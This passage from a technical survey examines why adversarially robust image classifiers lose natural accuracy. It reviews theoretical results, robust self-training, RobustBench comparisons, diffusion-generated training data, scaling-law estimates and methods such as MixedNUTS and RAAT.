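Later work extended the transport approach. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit bounds from the geometry of the classes in high dimensions. With more than two classes, matching examples in pairs can undercount errors. If an attacker can move a cat, a dog and a horse to the same point, a classifier gets at least two of the three wrong, but a matching pairs only two of them and so counts one error. Morris and colleagues credit García Trillos and co-workers with reformulating the problem for many classes as multimarginal optimal transport,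 which links all the classes at once.

### Why networks might miss a robust classifier

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it. Suggala and colleagues analysed data in which some features are always zero. The weights on these features never affect predictions on unperturbed inputs, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. An attacker can then change the prediction by perturbing those features. With d unused features, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size proportional to 1/√d is enough to raise the corrected adversarial risk to at least 95%. Adversarial training would penalise these weights, so the result explains why ordinary training gives fragile networks but not why adversarial training loses accuracy.

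In the experiments of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, adversarial training produced a classifier that was accurate and robust on the training images. On CIFAR-10, its natural accuracy fell from 99.8% on the training images to 83.5% on the test images, and its robust accuracy under PGD fell from 93.5% to 43.5%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. It raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly raised natural accuracy.

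Nakkiran proposed that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than accurate ones. In the example where each feature matches the label 51% of the time and rounding undoes any change of up to 1/2, suppose a classifier adds up k of the features without rounding and returns the sign of the sum. With one feature, its natural and robust accuracy are both 51%. With three, natural accuracy rises to 51.5%, but robust accuracy falls to 13.3% because the classifier is right under attack only if all three features match the label. Reaching 99% natural accuracy takes about 13,500 features, and robust accuracy is then practically zero.

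For these sums, Nakkiran proved that

R_adv(f) + R_nat(f)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ depends only on the budget and is about 0.16 for ε = 1/2. The natural risk is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k features are wrong. To survive an attack, the features' average product with the label must exceed ε, although its expected value is only 0.02. (Nakkiran's proof uses 0.01, a slip that barely changes γ.) The probability of this is at most e^(−k(ε − 0.02)²/2). Both expressions shrink exponentially with k, so robust accuracy is at most a fixed power of the natural risk.

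The inequality is loose, since at 99% natural accuracy it allows up to about 48% robust accuracy, while the true figure is close to zero. Morris and colleagues quote it for linear classifiers in general, but the proof covers only weights of 0 and 1. For arbitrary weights, Nakkiran's argument gives only a lower bound of about 11% on the adversarial risk at this budget.

A second construction makes the difference in complexity exponential. Each input consists of n random bits, z, and one extra number. The label is g(z), a function of the bits, and the extra number is ε if g(z) = 1 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that uses the extra number is always right, but an attacker with budget ε can change that number so that it no longer reveals the label. The classifier then has to compute g from the bits, and for some functions g, any algorithm that does noticeably better than guessing takes time exponential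 in n.

Inputs with different labels differ by 1 in at least one bit, so the classes are separated for ε below 1/2. The distance-based classifier is perfectly accurate and robust here, but using it amounts to computing g. Separation therefore guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but practical networks may not be able to compute it.

Some evidence suggests that complexity matters for images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks failed to learn under adversarial training, while larger ones succeeded. Suggala and colleagues also found that, at small perturbation budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger adversarially trained networks had lower natural risk. But a lack of capacity cannot fully explain why a network has 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.5% on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the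 difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

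## Accuracy lost when training data are few

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled every training image correctly, even under attack, yet made about eight more errors per hundred new images than an ordinary network. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) suspected that the network had too few training images. To rule out other causes, they constructed a problem in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, the model class contains that predictor, and training always finds the minimum of its loss.

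### A staircase and a straight line

This is a regression problem, so the natural error is the average squared error. Inputs are nearly always whole numbers, and the true value equals the input. An attacker may raise an input by up to a small ε without changing the true value. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step at each whole number, and it makes no errors on perturbed or unperturbed inputs.

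Training picks the cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that bends least among all those passing through the training points. If the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, ordinary training gives a straight line. This line correctly predicts 9 at an input of 9 and is off by at most ε at perturbed inputs.

Adding every perturbed copy of the five training inputs, each with its correct value, forces the curve to be flat just above an input of 4. It stays flat from there on because the fitting method penalises bending. At an input of 9 it predicts 4, a squared error of 25. The added points make this prediction much worse even though they are all correct.

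Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding perturbed points to the training data can increase natural error by an arbitrarily large factor. In a family of staircases where the number of training points grows in proportion to the number of steps, the ratio of natural error with perturbed points to natural error without them grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

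More data removes the problem, because a model trained on examples from every step no longer has to extrapolate. In the 2019 simulations, which added noise to the labels, the robust curve had higher natural error than the standard curve when samples were few, but lower error when there were many. When the true function was a flat line instead of a staircase, adversarial training helped at every sample size, because the simplest curve was also the robust one.

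### One extra point in a linear regression

The 2020 paper attributes the loss of accuracy to how training chooses among predictors that fit the data equally well. In a linear regression with more weights than training points, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the paper assumes that training picks the shortest one.

Suppose three independent features have mean 0, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 10. The true value is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The attacker may add c(1, 1, −1) to the input for any c between −1 and 1, which leaves x₁ + x₃ unchanged. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), with value 1.

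- Ordinary training picks the weights (0, 0, 1). The prediction misses x₁ entirely, so the natural error is 1, the variance of x₁.
- Adding the perturbed copy (1, 1, 0), also with value 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The shortest solution splits them evenly, giving (½, ½, 1). The attack no longer changes the prediction, but the natural error is (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75.

If x₁ follows a bell curve, the error under attack falls from about 3.6 to 2.75. The extra point therefore improves robustness but increases natural error, even though the true weights have zero error of both kinds.

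The extra point reveals the sum of two weights but not how to divide it. Training divides it evenly, without regard to how much each feature varies, and a mistake in the weight of a highly variable feature is expensive. For true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, and variances λ₁ and λ₂, Raghunathan and colleagues showed that the point raises the natural error exactly when

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

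With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, this means that the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

Their general theorem covers any number of features and extra points. Take the part of the true weight vector that the original data leave undetermined, and split it into v, which the extra points reveal, and w, which remains unknown. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the extra points lower the natural error by

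vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term, the benefit of learning v, is never negative. The second can be negative, because fitting v with the shortest weight vector can increase the error in other directions. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the natural error rises by 1.75.

Extra points do no harm if all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the combined data determine every weight. A single extra point is also safe if it lies along an eigenvector of Σ. The paper constructs a similar failure for training that minimises the sum of absolute weights instead of this measure of length. Neither rule describes exactly which solution a deep network reaches in training, so the theorem shows only a possible mechanism for the loss in such networks.

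### Robust self-training

The even split is a poor choice because it ignores how much each feature varies. Unlabelled inputs are enough to measure this variation. Robust self-training, which Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and other groups developed, uses them in two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data and use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
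2. Train a robust model on both sets, using perturbed inputs from each.

In the linear version, the second step is limited to weights that fit the labelled data and whose predictions no permitted perturbation can change. From these, it selects the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, the first two weights must still add up to 1, but the method now minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂² instead of θ₁² + θ₂². The solution is (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a natural error of 0.09, far below 1 and 2.75.

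Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this setting the natural error of robust self-training never exceeds that of the ordinary model, and that an attack does not increase it. The natural error is the squared distance between the model's weights and the true weights, with each direction scaled by how much the inputs vary along it. Robust self-training moves the ordinary solution to the nearest point of a flat set that contains the true weights, which cannot increase this distance. The proof assumes noise-free labels, a linear true function whose output no permitted perturbation changes, and unlimited unlabelled inputs.

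The 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 used 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, and the attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Later work replaced the unlabelled images with large sets of generated images.

| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
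| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised the natural and robust accuracy of each robust method but did not eliminate the trade-off. The more accurate robust network still had a natural accuracy 3.4 points lower than an ordinary network trained without the extra images, and 4.6 points lower than one trained with them. At perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, a smaller robust network reached natural accuracies of 95.6% and 95.2%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. This comparison favors the robust network, because the ordinary one was trained without the extra images.

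The ordinary model's labels contributed to the gain. A method that only penalised changes in the prediction on the unlabelled images had 83.2% natural accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy. The labels do not have to come from people. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from an extra training set and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy from it, within one point of the gain with the true labels.

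The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts of the image, natural accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

### How many samples robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how many training examples a classifier needs to be robust. Their data have two equally common classes and d features, which are normally distributed around the mean vector θ* in one class and −θ* in the other. The vector θ* has length √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4).

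Suppose there are a million features, each with a mean equal to the label (1 or −1) and a standard deviation of 10, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to 0.25. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights. With one training example, the correct label's score averages 1 per feature, which is enough for almost perfect natural accuracy. But the weights are so noisy that their average absolute value is about 8, so an attack lowers the score by 0.25 times 8, or 2 per feature, and robust accuracy is practically zero. With ten examples, the average absolute weight drops to about 2.65 and the attack lowers the score by only 0.66 per feature, so robust accuracy is almost perfect too.

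More generally, with n examples the noise in each weight is σ/√n, so an attack reduces the classifier's margin by roughly εσ/√n per feature. Keeping this reduction below 1 takes about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for attack budgets ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for an adversarial risk of at most 1%. A single example is enough for a natural risk that low.

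They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If θ* is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected adversarial risk is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ* very probably has no entry larger than ε. The attacker can then subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier can only guess.

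In that range, a classifier that always returns the same label is about as robust as any other, but its natural accuracy is 50%, while training on a single example is enough to reach 99% natural accuracy. The shortage of data therefore creates a trade-off that a larger training set would remove.

How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's example. Linear classifiers again needed far more examples for robustness, but when the inputs were rounded first, a single example was enough for any perturbation budget below 1. Adding a similar step to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, natural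 accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

Unlabelled data can replace most of the extra examples. Carmon and colleagues proved that in the bell-curve model, self-training reaches high robust accuracy with only as many labels as high natural accuracy requires, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion. In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues proved that, in the same model, a number of unlabelled points proportional to √d can close the gap between the lower bounds on natural and adversarial risk. Their training method uses altered copies of the labelled images instead of new images. These copies are not independent samples, so the theorem does not directly explain the method's results.

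### When more data widens the gap

Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and compared the natural accuracy of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. With few MNIST images, adversarial training raised natural accuracy. They suggest that the perturbed copies act as additional data when data are scarce. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, the initial benefit was smaller, and adversarial training also eventually lowered natural accuracy.

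On the full MNIST training set, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues measured a natural accuracy of 99.31% after ordinary training and 97.37% after adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed this loss to training that had not converged. With different random starting weights, their adversarially trained networks had a lower natural risk than ordinary ones, most clearly on small training sets. Another result from Tsipras and colleagues supports this explanation. Using unperturbed images for half of each training batch avoided most of the loss, raising natural accuracy to 99.17% while lowering robust accuracy only from 89.92% to 89.51%.

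On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in natural accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew from 1,250 images to the full 50,000, for perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. With only about 100 images, adversarial training could be slightly better than ordinary training. Together with the results of Tsipras and colleagues, this suggests that the gap first widens and then narrows as training data increase.

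Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that such a pattern can occur for linear predictors with weights of limited size when each class has a Gaussian distribution. Their loss was the negative of the correct label's score, so their gap is a difference in average score, not in error rate.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature's mean is 1 or −1, depending on the label, its standard deviation is 2 and the budget is 0.9. Ordinary training multiplies each example by its label, averages the results and gives the feature a weight of 1 or −1, matching the average's sign. Adversarial training should do the same if the average is larger than 0.9 in size, and otherwise give the feature zero weight. With 16 examples, the sign is right 98% of the time, but the average exceeds 0.9 only 58% of the time, so adversarial training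 often discards a feature that ordinary training uses well. With 2,500 examples, the average exceeds 0.9 more than 99% of the time, and the two methods nearly always agree. The gap in average loss is 0.17 with 4 examples, 0.38 with 16, 0.16 with 400 and less than 0.01 with 2,500.

When the budget is below the mean, raising it towards the mean increases the number of examples needed before the gap starts to shrink. When the budget is above the mean, adversarial training eventually discards the feature permanently, so the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

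In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) asked whether more data can make an adversarially trained model worse on unperturbed inputs. For the same linear loss, they report that at budgets somewhat below the mean, the model's loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added. This result depends on a mistake in the formula that both papers use for the robust weights. When a feature's average is smaller than the budget, the formula gives that feature a weight of the wrong sign, although a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss. With the correct weight, the gap that Chen and colleagues studied is half as large but rises and falls in the same way. The robust model's own loss no longer rises at budgets below the mean, so more data always helps there, but at budgets above the mean, more data still eventually hurts.

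Two other results from Min and colleagues do not depend on this formula. In simulations that counted errors directly, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, more data raised the natural risk for a while at budgets between 0.7 and 1. They also constructed a set of columns, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The classifier draws a boundary in each column, at height 0 unless the training data require a different height. If the budget is larger than 2μ, protecting a positive training point requires lowering the boundary below −μ, which puts the negative point on the wrong side. Each newly sampled column therefore adds an error, and natural risk rises with the size of the training set.

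### What unlimited data would remove

In the staircase and the linear regression, the trade-off disappears with unlimited data. The argument is short. Suppose that the best predictor f* has the same value at an input and at all its permitted perturbations. Then, for any other predictor f,

robust error of f* = natural error of f* ≤ natural error of f ≤ robust error of f.

The same predictor therefore minimises both errors. Raghunathan and colleagues used this to show that ordinary and adversarial training lead to the same predictor if the model class contains f* and training finds the minimum. For classification, the corresponding condition is that no perturbation within the budget changes the most probable label.

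The additional data requirement that Schmidt and colleagues identified also stops mattering with enough examples, because both risks become very small. If the means differ in size, the robust boundary can still turn slightly away from the Bayes boundary. The gap that Chen and colleagues found closes when the budget is below every nonzero mean but remains when the budget is larger than the means. The conflict in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature is sometimes wrong, also remains.

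Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated the shrinking accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 and concluded that more training data should eliminate it. They measured the gap only up to 50,000 images and at a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual one. At 8/255, adding half a million images still left a loss of at least 3.4 points. Those extra images had no human labels and came from a different collection, so it remains unclear whether more data of the original kind would remove the loss.

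## The accuracy cost measured on CIFAR and ImageNet

Most robust networks have lost more natural accuracy than the 3.4 points that Raghunathan and colleagues measured with extra images. In July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks. The robust networks came from four tracks: CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget, CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes.

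The last three columns show how many percentage points lower the robust models' natural accuracy is, on average, than an ordinary model's.

| Track | Robust models | Mean natural accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
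| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The best ordinary models have natural accuracies of 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet, and no robust model in any track reaches these accuracies.

### Why the reference changes the answer

The measured loss of natural accuracy depends on which ordinary model the robust one is compared with. One robust WideResNet-28-10, a common design for CIFAR images, has a natural accuracy of 92.44%. The loss is 2.3 points compared with RobustBench's ordinary network of the same design, which has 94.78%, and 3.6 points compared with the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for that design. Compared with the best ordinary model, the loss is 7.1 points.

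The best ordinary model is the right reference for someone choosing between a robust classifier and the most accurate one available. It is less useful for measuring the effect of adversarial training, because it may also have a better design and far more training data than the robust model. On ImageNet, the 91.00% belongs to CoCa, which its developers pre-trained on billions of other images. Bunzel also computed a reference that excludes models marked as using extra data, but it is still 91.00% because the source of the figures did not mark CoCa that way. Bunzel acknowledges that this marking is imperfect. The median ordinary model on ImageNet has 82.6% accuracy, and using it as the reference cuts the mean gap from 17.9 to 9.5 points.

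Comparing networks of the same design still leaves a difference in training data. Unlike the ordinary networks, the WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% natural accuracy was trained on 20 million generated images. Extra images would probably have helped the ordinary networks too, as they did in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, so a gap of 2.3 or 3.6 points may understate how much accuracy robust training loses.

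For many designs, nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary version, so Bunzel uses the accuracy of a related design, called a proxy match. Of the 184 models with a match, 94 have only a proxy match. For WideResNet-70-16, which many of the most robust networks use, the proxy is the 95.34% accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would be more accurate than that, the comparison understates the loss of accuracy. In the ℓ2 track, three robust networks of this design are more accurate than the proxy, by 0.17 to 0.40 percentage points.

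The CIFAR-100 proxies appear to contain an error. Bunzel lists a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% natural accuracy as 20.21 points below its proxy. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100. The largest gap in the track, 34.48 points for a network with 60.86% accuracy, implies the same reference. Measured against the 80.75% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the first network's gap would be only 5.6 points. The mean of 13.96 points for exact matches is therefore more reliable than 17.47, although it is based on only ten models.

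The averages also include defences that failed. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost natural accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Another, trained for certification, has a natural accuracy of only 44.73%. Among the ten most robust models in each track, the mean gap in natural accuracy to the best ordinary model is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞, 5.7 for ℓ2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

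The cost has fallen over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 had a mean natural accuracy of 62.56%, and those from 2024 had 77.35%. On CIFAR-10, the mean rose from 84.56% for 2020 to 93.16% for 2023, then fell to 91.42% for 2024. The comparison dates from 2026 but contains no robust model newer than 2024.

### The most robust network on the leaderboard

Bunzel's strongest CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attack has a natural accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It is an adversarially trained network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that removes small variations in the network's internal features around their averages.

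The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also records the best result of any other attack, which lowers this model's robust accuracy to 73.10%. The stronger attack replaces the MeanSparse operation with a smoother one when it computes gradients, so it has a usable gradient even where MeanSparse is flat. The original network, without MeanSparse, has a natural accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it now ranks first.

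The same correction changes the leader in the other three tracks. On ImageNet, for example, Bunzel gives the MeanSparse model 62.12% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues list it at 58.92%. That puts it behind a network with 59.68% robust and 78.62% natural accuracy.

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking had no entries from after 2024. New training methods have appeared since, but their published tests use smaller networks or less data, and their robust accuracy is about 20 points lower.

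A classifier lies on the frontier if no known classifier has higher natural or robust accuracy without doing worse on the other. Changing the stability weight β in TRADES mostly trades one accuracy for the other. A method moves the frontier, and so reduces the trade-off, if it improves one accuracy without lowering the other, with the same network and budget.

### Generated training images

The largest improvements have come from generated training images. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. After training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it can generate millions of new labelled ones, which adversarial training can use like the originals. This extends the idea behind robust self-training but does not require a large collection of real unlabelled images.

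The extra images help robustness carry over from training images to new ones, because the network has to learn patterns that hold across many examples instead of fitting each one separately.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one to test whether more realistic generated images would further improve robustness. Robust accuracy reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, gains of 4.58 and 8.03 points over the previous best. These results also beat methods that used additional real images.

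The leaderboard contains four networks of one design, WideResNet-70-16, that differ in their extra training images.

| Extra training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million from an older diffusion model | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a newer diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

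The last row has 8 points more natural accuracy and 13.6 points more robust accuracy than the row with no extra images, so the trade-off frontier moved a long way. Image quality also mattered, since 50 million better images gave higher accuracy of both kinds than 100 million worse ones. These networks also differ in other training details, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

A diffusion model can also help through its internal representations of images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to bring its own representations closer to the diffusion model's, which consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets and settings. The paper describes the diffusion model's representations as diverse and partially robust, which may make them a useful guide.

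### More computation and an estimated ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how much larger networks and more generated images could improve robustness. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million images each. The images came from seven generators of different quality. They used TRADES with β = 5 and trained each network on each image only once.

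They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large.

B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID is a measure of how much the statistics of generated and real images differ, and is zero if they match. For one of their best generators, with an FID of 1.76, the fitted E is 0.56. The formula predicts a loss of 0.61 with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times as many as their best network needed, and unlimited computation could lower the loss by only another 0.05. Perfect images would lower E to 0.48,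 so at that point better generators could help more than scale alone.

The formula also implies that the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, given good images, is to increase the number of weights and the number of images at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while natural accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.11%.

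With more computation, they trained the network that now leads the leaderboard, using 500 million training examples with seven generated images for every real one. Its robust accuracy was 3 points higher than the earlier record holder's, but its natural accuracy was only 0.4 points higher and still 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary model.

Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate the formula to perfect images and unlimited scale, and estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Approaching that figure would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of 2024. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine powers of ten is uncertain, and it assumes the same family of networks and the same way of training, so a better algorithm could follow a different curve.

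### Images that people also get wrong

To find out why robust accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the perturbed images and later the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed versions, and all three did worse on them. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the perturbed images correctly.

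If people labeled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full perturbed test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling the formula predicts, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for the formula.

The agreement is limited evidence because the perturbations targeted the network, not the participants. As the researchers acknowledge, 90.46% therefore does not measure human robust accuracy. An attack designed to fool people might lower it further. The figure also depends on which network the attack targeted, and the sample was only three colleagues.

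Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise, but for 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse after the attack.

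These images suggest that a budget of 8/255 can remove or change the true label for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. This can happen even though the images in the dataset lie much farther apart than 2ε, because a perturbed horse can look like a deer without being close to any particular deer in the dataset. Without the invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and human robust accuracy is estimated at 96.46%.

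Invalid test images limit robust accuracy, but they do not by themselves make a classifier misclassify unperturbed images. Invalid training images, however, could reduce natural accuracy. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also produce invalid images. The network then has to learn, for example, the label "horse" for an image that looks like another animal, which may well make it worse at recognising that animal.

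### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Another way to reduce the cost is to leave both kinds of network as they are and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run an accurate ordinary classifier and a robust one on the same image. If g_i(x) and h_i(x) are the probabilities that the ordinary and the robust classifier assign to label i, the mixture returns the label with the largest

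(1 − α)·g_i(x) + α·h_i(x),

where α lies between 1/2 and 1.

The ordinary classifier is often almost certain of a wrong label under attack. Bai and colleagues therefore always assign its preferred label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. This keeps its answers the same but prevents it from being more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose the two classifiers disagree. The robust one prevails only if its probability for its own label exceeds its probability for the ordinary classifier's label by more than

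(1 − α)/α.

At α = 1/2 the required difference is 1, so the robust classifier can never overrule the ordinary one, and an attacker would only have to fool the ordinary network. At α = 0.6 the required difference is 0.667. At α = 1 the ordinary classifier has no influence.

This rule works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right, even on attacked images. The following example uses three labels, α = 0.6, and two images.

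- An unperturbed cat. The ordinary classifier returns "cat". The robust one wrongly prefers "dog", with probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0.1 for frog. The mixture gives cat 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and dog 0.30, so it corrects the mistake.
- A dog under attack. The ordinary classifier returns "frog". The robust one correctly prefers "dog", with 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for each of the others. The mixture gives frog 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 and dog only 0.36, so it is wrong.

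Making the robust classifier more confident can fix the second case without spoiling the first. Doubling all of its scores squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. For the dog, they become 0.82 for "dog" and 0.09 for "frog", so the mixture now returns "dog", by 0.49 to 0.45. For the cat, the robust classifier still ranks "dog" first, but only by 0.60 to 0.38, so the mixture still returns "cat".

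Bai and colleagues use a more flexible three-parameter transformation that can treat confident and unconfident predictions differently. They choose the parameters and α to maximize natural accuracy at a required level of robustness, without training either network further. They test the mixture with a strengthened AutoAttack that accounts for both networks.

The comparison below is with a strong single robust network from the leaderboard in each case.

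| Dataset | Single network: natural | Single network: robust | MixedNUTS: natural | MixedNUTS: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture recovers almost 8 points of natural accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robust accuracy compared with the robust network. Because it does not improve both measures, it is a different point on the frontier by that comparison. But its natural accuracy is higher than that of any single network in the CIFAR-100 ranking, where the highest is 75.22%. Mixing therefore extends the frontier to natural accuracies that robust training alone has not reached, but it requires running two networks for every image.

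Changing α or the transformation moves the mixture along this extended frontier. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixture from the same group, was more accurate and less robust on CIFAR-100, with 85.21% natural accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 its natural accuracy was 95.23%, which is 4.27 points below the best ordinary model and the smallest such gap in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison.

### Training only some images less harshly

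Robust Alignment, a 2026 method from Wang and colleagues, changes adversarial training itself. It starts from an experiment on training images near the decision boundary, which the network labelled correctly but an attack could make it mislabel with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255 instead of 8/255). Weakening the training attack on these images barely affected the network's robustness and, at an appropriate strength, raised its natural accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness.

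Their method, called RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for example with different crops, and attacks both. It then penalizes the network if its prediction for a blend of the attacked copies differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. This penalty is meant to make the network's output change gradually as the image changes, instead of staying fixed up to the boundary and then jumping.

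The matched comparisons on CIFAR-10 use the same network and no extra images. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ attacker.

| Network | Baseline | Baseline: natural | Baseline: robust | With RAAT: natural | With RAAT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Plain adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
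| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 82.76% | 51.65% |

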